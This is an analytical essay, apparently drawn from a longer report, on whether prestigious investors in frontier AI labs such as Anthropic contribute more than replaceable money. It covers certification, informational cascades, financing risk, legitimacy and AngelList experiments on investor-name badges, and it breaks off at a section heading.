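# What prestigious investors give AI labs besides money: endorsement, further capital and political cover

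## The replaceability argument and what it may leave out

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best known. The work takes enormous computing power, and labs without a rich parent company pay for much of it with investors' money. Some people have bought shares in the labs despite fearing that this work could end in disaster. Their usual defence is the replaceability argument: an investor does little or no harm, because others would have supplied the same money.

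The replaceability argument justifies only the investor's money. A respected investor also brings a reputation, which may reassure an engineer weighing a job offer, encourage the next investor, soften public suspicion or make officials slower to act against the company. If someone else would have invested the same amount but without the same reputation, the argument leaves out that difference. How much the difference matters depends on how engineers, investors and officials actually behave.

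Critics call the work risky because the labs are trying to build AI that surpasses people and improves itself before anyone knows how to control such systems. In November 2026 *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, charged that Anthropic warns of AI that could "concentrate power and escape human control" and still "races to build it first". According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. Anthropic does not deny the danger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) lists safety risks among the company's warnings ahead of its stock market listing, and the company says new money pays for safety research, among other things.

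### How labs raise money

A private company raises money in rounds named by letter, starting early on with Series A, then B, C and so on. In each round, one or a few lead investors agree on a price per share with the company, and others buy alongside them. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led its Series H in May 2026, which raised $65 billion, more than five hundred times as much. Anthropic (2026) announced a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the cash just raised. The Series H investors therefore got a little under 7 percent of the company, and the price they paid implied that the rest was worth $900 billion.

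Investment firms like these four invest for the return. A strategic investor invests partly for business reasons, as when a cloud or chip supplier buys shares in a customer. A sovereign wealth fund invests on behalf of a state. In January 2026, Singapore's fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue were each about to put $1.5 billion into an Anthropic round of up to $25 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026).

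A company can also sell shares to the general public in an initial public offering (IPO), as Anthropic did in November 2026. According to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026), the company and some existing shareholders would sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A separate $26 billion placement would go to cornerstone investors, also known as anchor investors, who publicly commit to buying before or alongside an offering. Google, Nvidia and AMD led this group, which also included Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. It consisted largely of companies that sell chips or cloud computing to the AI industry.

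At the top of the price range, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion counting stock options and restricted shares, and closer to $1 trillion without them. The final price was $83 a share, and The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

### The argument step by step

The replaceability argument is much older than the AI industry. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in 1975, and Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of course notes on Glover, gives a standard case in which a chemist thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but someone else will take the weapons laboratory job if the chemist turns it down. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* calls the arms trade's version the inconsequence argument. After Hong Kong's police used British-made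 tear gas on demonstrators in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called this "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) applies the reasoning to people who take lucrative and morally controversial jobs to give the earnings away. An investor who means to spend the profits of AI on making AI safer is in much the same position.

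For a frontier lab, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capital is abundant. If one investor withholds a sum that the lab wants, others will supply it.
2. One investor's money is interchangeable with another's. It buys the same chips and pays the same salaries.
3. So the lab has the same resources, and does the same things with them, whether or not this investor takes part.
4. What counts against an act is the harm it adds, and this investment adds little or none.

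The last step is a moral premise. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find it natural, but many other people reject it. The factual part of the argument depends on abundance and interchangeability.

It seems safe to assume that capital is abundant for the largest labs in late 2026, so if one investor withdrew, another would take its place. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors ordered several times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, and the final price was above the advertised range. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in its listing in June, and OpenAI was raising another $30 billion privately.

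Still, the amount of capital available depends on the price. Dina reports that six weeks before Anthropic set its terms, guidance to investors had pointed to a valuation close to $2 trillion, which then fell to $1.4 trillion. Heavy demand at the lower valuation is weak evidence of demand at the higher one. The questions Christensen would ask an arms exporter apply here almost unchanged: how much are the other suppliers offering, when, and at what price? If a lab gets the same sum six months later, or has to give up more shares for it, other investors have only partly replaced the money.

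*How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value* (Gilson, Brest and Wolfson, 2018) applies a similar test to investors who want to do good. Their investment creates social value only if it makes capital cheaper than the commercial market would, or brings expertise that the company lacks. Consistency seems to require the same test for harm, so an investor can't take credit for the good companies in a portfolio and excuse the rest by saying that someone else would have funded them.

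The age of the company also matters. Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020), in *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, reviewed 64 studies and found that the cost of outside finance holds back small and young firms much more than large, established ones. This suggests that Series A money is harder to replace than Series H money, though a start-up with famous founders may be an exception. Investors in shares that already trade on an exchange are the easiest to replace, because the company gets nothing when one holder sells to another. Gilson and colleagues think it "virtually impossible" to change a company's behaviour by such trades. In *Ethical AI investments?*, a forum thread, one contributor made a chain of admittedly crude guesses about Microsoft and concluded that selling a $300,000 stake might reduce the company's AI spending by about $500. But the forum writer ashl disputes the common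 claim that big technology companies hold so much cash that supporting their share price cannot affect their AI spending.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, also points out that replacement happens in chains. Whoever takes a job displaces another candidate, who takes a different job and displaces a third person, and so on. Funding rounds should work the same way. An investor who takes up part of Anthropic's round displaces another investor, whose money may go to a rival lab or to something unconnected with AI. Anthropic ends up no richer in either case, but the industry as a whole might end up with more money.

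### Adding the name

Treating investors as interchangeable is reasonable when they provide only money, but much less so when they also lend a prestigious name, which is useful largely because few others have one like it.

The abundance of capital is itself some reason to doubt the replaceability argument. Christensen remarks that a buyer of weapons would not normally go to a particular supplier unless that supplier had some advantage over the others. A lab offered several times more money than it wants can likewise choose its investors, and if it chooses them on anything besides price, then something besides money sets them apart. That could be prestige, but it could also be access to scarce chips, patience, or a willingness to leave the management alone.

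Compare the world in which an investor takes part with the world in which that investor stays away. The difference has two parts:

*difference = money × (1 − chance the money is replaced) + name effect × (1 − chance the name is replaced)*

"Money" is the sum invested, and the chance that it is replaced is the probability that others would have supplied it on about the same terms. Multiplying the sum by the chance that it is not replaced gives the money term, the capital that would otherwise have been missing. The "name effect" is whatever changes because outsiders know who invested, compared with the same sum from an anonymous source. The chance that the name is replaced is the probability that an equally persuasive investor would have stepped in. Multiplying the name effect by the chance that the name is not replaced gives the name term, the effects of the investor's identity that would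 otherwise have been missing.

Adding the two terms requires a common unit, which could be the amount the lab would have to spend to get the same result by other means. The name effect can also be negative, because a disreputable backer may put off recruits and one party's funding sometimes drives other funders away (crowding-out).

Even if the replaceability argument is entirely right that an investor's money makes no difference, the investor's name may still matter. A dozen funds may be ready with the cash while none of them has the same standing. In other cases, both the money and the name are replaceable. Any one of the four firms that led Anthropic's Series H could probably have dropped out without leaving the round short of reputable names. The Series A is harder to judge, and people who shared the same worries about AI disagreed about it. Tallinn invested, while the computer scientist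 Wei Dai turned down the chance.

### Four routes

*The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, a review that draws on four academic disciplines, distinguishes 15 mechanisms by which shareholders influence companies. Only some of them depend on who the shareholder is. For a frontier lab, four routes are worth separating because each works through a different audience.

Certification is the effect of a reputable party's stake on what outsiders believe about a company's quality. Recruits are the most important audience here. An engineer with several offers cannot audit a lab's finances or inspect its safety practices, but can find out who owns shares in it. If one of the owners has a reputation for care and would lose money by being wrong, the stake works as a signal, an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see. Companies that already have strong reputations may benefit less.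 Kölbel and colleagues describe research on firms that won a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with good environmental and social records. Nearly half of the firms never publicised it, and those with strong reputations were the most likely not to.

Crowding-in occurs when one party's funding causes others to fund more than they otherwise would have. It affects later investors, and at AI labs it may work through valuations. Bargaining over the price of a round naturally starts from the price of the last one, so a respected investor who pays a high price may raise what later funders are willing to pay. The lab then gives up fewer shares for every dollar. Anthropic's valuation rose from the $350 billion under discussion in January 2026 to $965 billion in May. But the business was growing too, and run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year,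 went from $47 billion in May to about $81 billion at the end of October. Crowding-in also has a weakness that the other routes lack. If capital is abundant, the later investors whom a respected name attracts are replaceable too, and the lab might have raised as much without them.

An organization has moral legitimacy when the public, including customers and journalists, generally sees it and its activity as proper and acceptable. This differs from expecting it to make money, since many people regard tobacco companies as sound investments but disreputable businesses. An investor known for conscience, such as a charity or a philanthropist who funds AI safety, could make a lab look responsible to people who know nothing else about it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* attempts the opposite. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public",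 and they oppose that branding with their own reputations and no money.

Political cover is protection from regulation, criticism or hostile official action that a company gains from who backs it. A backer might provide it through access, by getting the lab a hearing with officials that it could not get alone, or through exposure, when a government or its allies would lose money if the lab suffered. Fortune (2026) reports an example of access. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of its large shareholder Amazon, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Such a meeting falls well short of protection, but few of Anthropic's roughly 270 smaller investors could have expected to get one.

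### What the name term requires

A prestigious investor's name has an effect only if some recruit, other investor, member of the public or official acts differently because of who invested. A lab advertising its backers, or critics resenting them, is not enough to show this. Direct evidence of such an effect is thin. Kölbel and colleagues looked for studies of investors' endorsements and found too little evidence to show an effect on what companies do. They found no evidence for demonstration, in which investors encourage others to follow their lead. They were studying sustainable investing, and a shortage of studies there leaves the question open for AI labs. Anyone who does find a pattern has to rule out a selection effect, in which reputable investors appear influential because they pick companies that would have done well anyway.

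When the replaceability argument is applied to reputation, it raises the same questions about timing and terms. There may have been no equally prestigious investor waiting to take the same place. An investor with a rare reputation who joins an early round is much harder to replace than one famous fund among several.

The effects of an investor's name also have to matter for risk. A slightly higher valuation may change only how the founders and later shareholders divide the company. But the name can affect risk if it attracts an engineer who speeds up the training of more powerful models, or helps keep a law from passing. It could also count in the investor's favour if it draws in people who make the lab more careful.

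## Theory: when a respected name should change what others do

Economists have theories of certification and crowding-in, and sociologists have theories of legitimacy. These theories sometimes differ on when a respected name should matter most.

### Why anyone should believe a stake

The standard account of signals, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), asks when education can show employers how productive an applicant will be, which they cannot see directly. In its example, a weak worker is worth 1 to an employer and a strong worker is worth 2. Education makes neither more productive, but a level of education *y* costs a weak worker *y* and a strong worker only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone whose education reaches 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker would net 0.5 with that education and 1 without any, so skips it. A strong worker would net 1.25 with it, so gets it. Employers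 find that their educated workers are worth 2, so they keep paying them 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two types in the same way.

If education were equally hard for more and less able workers, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a famous backer's support is informative only if it is harder for a weak company to win than for a strong one. An investor who spends weeks going through the accounts and questioning the staff creates that difference, while a celebrity who endorses anyone for a fee does not.

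Spence left out of his analysis people prominent enough to have a reputation for reliable signals. He observed that reputation makes their signals credible, as the cost of education does for job seekers. Certification theory deals with such people, and Booth and Smith (1986), in *Capital Raising, Underwriting and the Certification Hypothesis*, applied it to underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares. Buyers know less than insiders and worry that the price doesn't reflect bad news, so a reputable bank can earn a fee by vouching for the price. The fee should be higher when more of the risk is specific to the company, because outsiders find that part hardest to judge.

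Booth and Smith tested this on 964 share issues from 1971 to 1982 by companies that were already listed. Fees followed the predicted pattern among industrial companies but not among banks and public utilities, which Booth and Smith explain by saying that regulation limits the cost of certifying those companies. This evidence is indirect, since an underwriter might also charge more for risky shares simply because they are harder to sell. But they found no link between fees and general market risk, which counts somewhat against that reading. They also found that a company can sell its shares at a discount instead of paying for certification, which suggests that a respected name is worth the discount the company no longer has to give.

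Megginson and Weiss (1991), in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings*, extended the theory to venture capitalists, who buy into young private companies and later take them public. They argue that outsiders will believe a certifier only under three conditions:

- The certifier has a reputation to lose by vouching for overpriced shares.
- That reputation is worth more than the most the certifier could make from one false endorsement.
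- The endorsement is expensive for the company, and more expensive the less outsiders can see.

Megginson and Weiss think that venture capitalists meet all three. Established firms return to the market repeatedly and need buyers to trust them. They typically fund fewer than one proposal in a hundred and demand large holdings for modest sums. Venture capitalists who keep their shares after the offering also give up the chance to profit from overstating the company's worth, which acts as a bond.

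Some investors in AI labs look less convincing by these standards. A chip supplier that buys shares in a lab it supplies may profit even if the shares do badly, because the lab spends the money on chips. Outsiders therefore have reason to discount the supplier's opinion of what the lab is worth, although it may know better than anyone how much computing the lab uses.

An investor's stake also backs only some claims about a lab. A fund that holds on to its shares loses money if they turn out to be worth less than it paid, but it may lose nothing for years if the lab is profitable and careless about safety. Reputation has the same weakness, since investors lose standing only for mistakes that come to light. A stake is good evidence of safety only if the investor could inspect the lab's safety practices and would lose standing reasonably soon for being wrong about them.

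A company's success after winning a famous backer does not prove the theory, because the backer's money, advice or introductions may explain the success instead of the signal. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) describes the same difficulty with education. Educated people earn more whether schooling makes them more able or only identifies those who already are, so ordinary data look alike in both cases. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to observe unusual combinations, such as able people without schooling. For investors, the useful combination is a company that has a famous backer without the audience knowing it. An experiment on the start-up platform AngelList came close to this by varying who saw a badge marking a company's top investors.

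### How one purchase moves the next investor

Investors also learn from each other's decisions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide in turn, each with some private evidence. Each person sees what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. Sooner or later the earlier decisions outweigh any one person's evidence, and an informational cascade begins, in which everyone copies the people before them.

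Suppose a company is equally likely to be good or bad. A renowned investor judges such companies correctly 85% of the time and an ordinary investor 60% of the time, and each buys only if their evidence is favourable. A follower who is also right 60% of the time has unfavourable evidence about the company, then sees one of these investors buy. How likely is the company to be good, depending on which investor bought?

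The calculation is easiest using the odds that the company is good, which start at 1 to 1. The renowned investor is 85/15, or 5.67, times as likely to buy a good company as a bad one, so the purchase multiplies the odds by 5.67. The follower's own bad evidence multiplies them by 40/60, or 0.67. That gives odds of 3.78 to 1, a probability of 79%, so the follower should buy. A purchase by an ordinary investor multiplies the odds by only 60/40, or 1.5, which cancels the follower's bad evidence and leaves the probability at 50%.

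So after the renowned investor buys, the follower buys despite bad evidence, and so does everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that, when evidence is either good or bad, everyone follows the best-informed person if that person decides first. They concede that such a decisive leader is often unrealistic, and that under more general assumptions the first person would have disproportionate influence but would not determine what everyone else does.

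Ordinary investors can also start a cascade, but a weaker one. If the first two buy, a third with bad evidence puts the chance that the company is good at 53% and buys too. The figure is barely above 50% because the second buyer may have been undecided and tossed a coin. Later purchases carry no information, since those investors would have bought whatever their evidence. An onlooker with no private evidence would therefore put the chance at 63% after two ordinary purchases and still at 63% after a hundred more, compared with 85% after one purchase by the renowned investor.

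The weaker cascade is also easier to break. Public bad news should stop a follower who is 53% confident if it is right more than 53% of the time, but it must be right more than 79% of the time to stop one who is 79% confident.

A renowned investor can even reverse a run of refusals. Suppose two ordinary investors have visibly turned the company down. A third ordinary investor with good evidence should still refuse, because the probability is only 47%. A renowned investor with good evidence gets 77% and buys. The next follower then gets 69%, even with bad evidence. In this case, no number of ordinary investors could have had the same effect.

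Investors rarely announce the deals they turn down. Several venture capitalists turned down Google in 1999, and one of those firms, Bessemer, now keeps a public list of the successes it missed. Other investors at the time would have seen who bought Google's shares but not who had declined. Investors who forget about such refusals will overestimate how much a purchase tells them about a company.

The herd can also be badly wrong. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better, at 51% to 49%. Then 99 of them get private evidence that B is better, but the one person whose evidence favours A arrives first and chooses A. For the second person, the two pieces of evidence cancel, and the slight initial preference decides for A. The third person learns nothing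 from that choice and so is in the same position, as is everyone after them, and all 100 eat at A. Each person chooses sensibly, but copying hides their own evidence from everyone behind them. A cascade behind the renowned investor also rests on one judgement, so it goes wrong 15% of the time, however many people join it.

The diners in Banerjee's model care only about the food, but professional fund managers also want to look competent to their clients. Banerjee contrasts his model with an earlier one by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which this desire causes herding. Such managers might copy a famous investor even if they don't think the investor knows anything, because clients forgive a mistake more easily when others made it too.

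The 85% figure is probably far too high for very young companies. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a study of one large and successful American venture firm, whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual performance was 0.1, and nearly 60% of the investments returned less than the firm had put in. The study covered only deals that the firm had funded, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless companies than at ranking the rest. If the renowned investor is right 65% of the time, the follower with bad evidence ends at 55% instead of 79%. Much of the name effect then disappears, unless followers still believe the 85% figure.

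The example also holds the share price fixed. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and will be worth $1 if the company is good and nothing if it is bad. After the renowned investor buys, the company could raise the price to 85 cents. Followers with good evidence, who see an 89% chance that the company is good, would still buy, while those with bad evidence, who see a 79% chance, would decline. Everyone would be using their own judgement again, and the herd would be gone. Critics have made this objection to herding models in general, adding that real investors choose how much to invest, whereas the models allow only yes or no. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that neither objection is fatal once investors in the models can choose when to invest. Even if the higher price ends the herd, the name still benefits the company, which now gets 85 cents for a share that used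 to sell for 50. At an AI lab, a name effect might therefore show up in the valuation even if the number of investors stayed the same.

The same purchase does very little for a company that everybody already admires. Suppose the odds that the company is good are already 100 to 1, a probability of 99.0%. The renowned investor's purchase again multiplies the odds by 5.67, to 567 to 1, which raises the probability to 99.8%. An engineer who wanted to be 75% sure before accepting a job would have accepted without the purchase.

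The best-known labs had reached something like this position by the time of Anthropic's share sale, if "good" means having able staff and a product that people pay for. But informed investors could still see near even odds that a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and be just as unsure whether it is safe. So a famous name might still persuade others about a famous lab, but only on a question that remains open and that the investor is well placed to answer.

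### Funding that depends on later funding

In a cascade, people copy a purchase because of what the buyer may know about the company. A purchase could also matter because it changes what people expect from other funders. A company that needs several rounds before it can support itself may run out of money between rounds even though nothing is wrong with it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) call this danger financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, and their model shows how it can arise even when every investor is rational.

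Suppose a round costs $100 million. Afterwards, there is a 50% chance that a larger company offers to buy the start-up, a 20% chance that the project fails and a 30% chance that it needs another round. The buyer pays $300 million if the start-up could have raised its next round instead, but only $100 million if it could not, since the founders would have no alternative. Investors also watch the mood of the market, which is good or bad and has an 80% chance of staying the same until the next round. These values come from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's charts, put into dollars. By their formulas, with a 10% discount rate, the investment is worth $23 million more than it costs when the mood is good and $35 million less when it is bad. Investors therefore fund the company in good times and refuse it in bad times, and both decisions are right because each investor correctly expects the others to do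 the same.

In this model, the investors together always have enough capital for every worthwhile project. Even so, others may not step in when one investor stays out, because each is waiting for the rest. The replaceability argument rests on the assumption that they will step in if capital is abundant.

This problem affects only companies of middling quality, because investors' expectations don't change whether strong or hopeless ones get money. Even for a middling company, the prospect of missing later rounds isn't enough to deter investment. If a project were a series of favourable coin tosses, it would be worth funding one toss even if nobody would fund the next. The expectation has to damage the company now, as it does here by lowering the sale price. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention that it could also do so if nervous employees look for other jobs or customers delay their purchases. Both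 seem plausible for a young AI lab whose main asset is its researchers.

In the model, one rich backer cannot solve the problem just by having enough money for the next round. When the mood turns bad, a backer with another $100 million in the bank faces the same poor prospects as everyone else and keeps the money. Buyers foresee this and still lower their offers. The exception is a backer rich enough never to need other investors. At a discount rate of 10%, that takes $50 million for a company that needs $5 million a round, and $1 billion for the company in the example.

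A binding promise does work. If the backer commits to the next round whatever the mood, the sale price stays at $300 million, and in bad times the investment goes from losing $35 million to gaining about $30 million. But it is hard to write a contract that holds the backer to the promise when the mood turns and releases the backer if the project fails. Without such a contract, the backer may have to keep funding a failed project. That risk costs about $18 million, which cuts the gain to $12 million. The cost rises with the chance of failure, so the most experimental companies are the hardest to protect.

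A wealthy backer can thus lead everyone to fund the company, but only if others believe that the backer will keep investing. A reputation for standing by its companies might create that belief where a contract cannot, because others may take the investor's first cheque as a promise of more. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf discuss investors who cultivate a reputation for not closing projects quickly, and who therefore have to avoid the riskiest ones.

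Applying this to famous names goes beyond the model, because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume that the mood changes for outside reasons and that each investor is too small to affect it. But the investors in the model coordinate by watching a public signal, and a famous investor's purchase could be one. If so, the belief that the name matters would be partly self-fulfilling, because the company would survive on the money the name attracted.

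### Approval is a separate matter

Cascades and financing risk both concern whether a company is a good investment, not whether people think it ought to exist. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes between pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A programmer who saves hours a day with a lab's model has a reason to support the lab, and so does a shareholder whose shares have doubled. Moral legitimacy rests on approval instead. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand and taken for granted. Few people have considered whether there should be banks, for example.

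An investor's purchase can be evidence that a lab will be profitable without being evidence that the investor approves of it. A purchase raises the odds that a lab is responsible only if the investor is more likely to buy into a responsible lab than a reckless one. A fund that looks only at returns is equally likely to buy into either if they have the same prospects, so its purchase leaves the odds unchanged, however good its record. Suppose instead that a foundation invests in 60% of the responsible labs it looks at and 20% of the reckless ones. Its purchase triples the odds, which would raise someone's confidence that the lab is responsible from 50% to 75%, even if the foundation had a terrible record of picking profitable companies.

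A rise in valuation after a famous fund invests is therefore evidence that other investors expect to make money. To find out whether the lab has gained moral legitimacy, a researcher would have to ask the public or look at the behaviour of people who care about more than pay and returns. Some of them may think worse of the lab if they see the fund as greedy.

Cognitive legitimacy probably depends more on familiarity than on prestige, so many ordinary shareholders could add more to it than one famous shareholder. If millions of ordinary pension accounts hold a lab's shares, the lab may come to seem as normal as a bank, even without a famous owner.

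### What the evidence should show

If these theories are right, several patterns should appear in the evidence.

1. *Names should matter more for young companies that are hard to judge.* People start near even odds about such companies and have little else to go on. Megginson and Weiss expect certification to appeal most to young, fast-growing companies that spend heavily on research, which is a fair description of an AI lab at its Series A. Financing risk also falls hardest on companies with many rounds ahead of them.

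2. *Names should matter more when the endorser has relevant expertise.* Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A celebrated machine-learning researcher who buys shares should impress engineers considering a job. A sovereign wealth fund is more likely to impress other funds. A long record of picking profitable software companies is not much of a qualification for judging whether a lab is safe.

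3. *A name should matter less when there are many equal names.* If several renowned investors with 85% accuracy judge a company independently, the first purchase takes an onlooker from 50% to 85%, the second to 97% and the third to 99.5%. A fourth adds less than half a percentage point. If the later ones were partly copying the first, their purchases add even less. Cognitive legitimacy may be an exception, since it could grow with the number of owners.

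4. *An effect on beliefs should depend on the audience seeing the name.* If a company does equally well when nobody knows who its backer is, then the backer is either helping in some other way or good at choosing companies. A backer who sells soon after investing should also be less persuasive than one who stays.

The rival prediction is that a new investor, even a widely admired one, can crowd out others. Other funders may decide that the company no longer needs them, or find that the admired investor has pushed the price too high. A strategic investor may deter its own competitors, who don't want to strengthen a company tied to a rival. If the investor is a government fund, private investors may worry about political interference.

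The two predictions are easy to confuse, because a round with a famous investor and a dozen others looks like crowding-in. Suppose a lab wants $1 billion and other investors would have supplied all of it. A famous fund joins with $300 million, and the others supply $700 million. It looks as if $700 million followed a famous name, but the fund displaced $300 million of other investors' money. This kind of crowding-out happens whenever a lab has already decided how much to raise and has more offers than it needs. The name could still have raised the price of the shares or helped with a later round. To show that it brought in more money, a researcher has to estimate what the others would have invested without it, which can't be worked out from the number of co-investors.

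## Randomized experiments on investors' names

Researchers can measure the effect of a famous investor's name by hiding it from some people at random. The company and its bank balance are the same for both groups, so any difference in behaviour comes from knowing who invested. Researchers have run experiments like this on job seekers, private investors and charity donors, but not on people making decisions about a frontier AI lab.

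### Job seekers

*Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses how users of AngelList Talent, a job site for start-ups, responded to small badges that the site added to its search results between 5 February and 7 April 2020. One badge marked start-ups that had money from any of 23 top venture capital firms. Another, "Recently Funded", marked start-ups that had raised money in the past six months. The badges were always accurate, and the site showed each one to a random half of its users, so two people could find the same start-up and only one of them would see its badge.

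The sample covers 15,221 searches by 8,187 job seekers in the United States. Users clicked on 1.82% of the results for start-ups with a top investor. The investor badge raised the chance of a click by 0.54 percentage points, or 30%, and the chance of a submitted application by 0.29 points, or 67%. The "Recently Funded" badge had no statistically significant effect on either.

This design separates the name from the money because the start-ups had already received the money, along with any advice the investor gave, whether or not a particular user saw the badge. The result also can't be explained by investors picking better companies, since each start-up is compared with itself. If badges worked just by catching the eye, or if job seekers mainly wanted an employer with cash, the "Recently Funded" badge should have worked too.

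The second check is less conclusive than it looks, because only 2% of results displayed the "Recently Funded" badge, which makes the estimate imprecise. The estimated effect on clicks is 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from -0.2 to 0.6, which includes the investor badge's 0.54 points. Of the 93 users who left feedback on the funding badge, 88% said it was helpful, compared with 79% of the 175 who left feedback on the investor badge. So there is good evidence that job seekers care who the investors are, but much weaker evidence that they don't care about recent funding.

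The 67% figure also needs some caution. The averages in the paper imply about 166 applications from results with the investor badge and 118 from a nearly equal number without it, a gain of about 40%. Bernstein and colleagues get 67% from a regression that adjusts for differences between start-ups. The same rough calculation for clicks gives 33%, close to the published 30%, so the effect on clicks is more certain than the effect on applications.

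In theory, names should matter more for young companies, and here they did. The table gives the investor badge's effect in percentage points.

| Group | Clicks | Submitted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Start-ups that had not reached Series B | +0.94 | +0.56 |
| Start-ups at Series B or later | +0.33 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Job seekers in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Boston | +0.82 | +0.44 |
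| Job seekers elsewhere | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

The badge had almost no effect outside the three big start-up regions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest this is because people in those three regions know more about venture capital and have more start-ups to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so many of their recruits probably resemble the people who responded to the badge. But both companies are far beyond Series B, where the badge had less effect.

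The badge did not seem to attract only weak candidates. Bernstein and colleagues found that job seekers responded to it similarly regardless of their experience and whether or not they had a degree from a top university or a graduate degree. Start-ups were also about as likely to ask for an introduction to applicants who had seen the badge as to those who had not. Hiring took place off the site, so nobody knows how many of the extra applicants got jobs.

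The badge for a start-up funded by Kleiner Perkins read "Same Investor as Amazon", and the firm's own name appeared only when the user hovered over the badge. According to an earlier draft, *Reputation Spillovers in Venture Capital* (2021), AngelList chose this wording because its research suggested that users might not recognise the names of top firms. Few people seem to have thought it meant that Amazon had invested, since 92% of the 300 online survey workers to whom the researchers showed the badge understood it. Users also responded differently to different investors who had the same badge, which suggests that some did look at the name. But an investor's reputation may do little to help recruitment until someone explains it to the recruits.

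These results measure the effect of a top investor's name, but not how likely the start-up was to get an equally good name from another investor. If Accel had invested in a start-up instead of Sequoia, the start-up would still have had a badge. Each start-up got only one investor badge, however many top investors it had, so the experiment can't show whether a second famous name adds anything. Some of the extra applicants might otherwise have applied to other start-ups in the same search results. For AI risk, it matters whether a name brings engineers into the industry or only moves them from one lab to another.

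### Private investors

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, ran a similar test on angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. AngelList regularly emailed them about start-ups that were raising money. An email could describe the founding team, the company's sales or users (its "traction"), and its current investors, but AngelList included each of these only if it was impressive enough. For the experiment, the site randomly left out some of the information that had qualified. A recipient whose email didn't mention current investors therefore had reason to think the start-up had no notable backers.

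The working version, *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (2014), reports on 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups, which AngelList sent to 4,494 investors in the summer of 2013. Recipients opened about half of the emails and clicked through to the company's profile from 16.5% of those they opened. Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points. Information about traction raised it by 1.6 points and about current investors by 1.0, but neither effect was statistically significant. In the published article, too, the average investor responds strongly to information about the founding team, but not to traction or existing lead investors.

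The data can't establish that investors care more about a start-up's founders than about its backers. The 95% confidence interval for current investors runs from about -1.5 to 3.5 points, which includes the 2.2 points for the team. The data do limit the effect of the backers' names to at most roughly a fifth more clicks.

The differences between experienced and inexperienced investors are more informative. Among people who had invested at least once before, naming the current investors changed the click rate by -0.1 points (interval -2.6 to 2.4). Among the 18% who had never invested, it raised the rate by about 7 points. These beginners also responded to information about the team and traction. Bernstein and colleagues then ranked investors by past success and by their following on the site. On both measures, naming current investors raised the click rate by about 5 points in the bottom quarter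 and hardly changed it among the rest. When they ranked people by number of investments instead, the gap between the bottom quarter and the rest was only 2 points and not significant. The evidence for a name effect is therefore mixed among people who have made a few investments.

Bernstein and colleagues consider two explanations. Experienced investors may have learned that a start-up's current backers don't predict success very well, or beginners may rely more on other signals because they find it harder to judge a founding team. The second explanation fits the theory that people with little evidence of their own should give more weight to what others do.

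Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, that the experiment looked at investors' initial filtering of companies. He said early-stage investors might cut 1,000 business plans a year to 50 meetings and then to two investments. Anyone who clicked on an email saw the company's full profile, including whatever the email had left out, so the researchers couldn't test whether the names affected actual investments. About 15% of clicks led to a request for an introduction and 3% to a reported investment. An experienced investor might ignore the backers when sorting through email but care about them when deciding how much to pay or judging whether the company will be able to raise its next round.

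The experiment also gives some idea of how misleading ordinary data can be. When the researchers looked only at emails that left nothing out, the apparent effect of the team doubled to 4.6 points and that of traction rose to 3.7, while the estimate for current investors rose only slightly, to 1.3. Start-ups with good teams and good sales probably have better ideas too, and investors can see this in the rest of the email.

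### Combinations of signals

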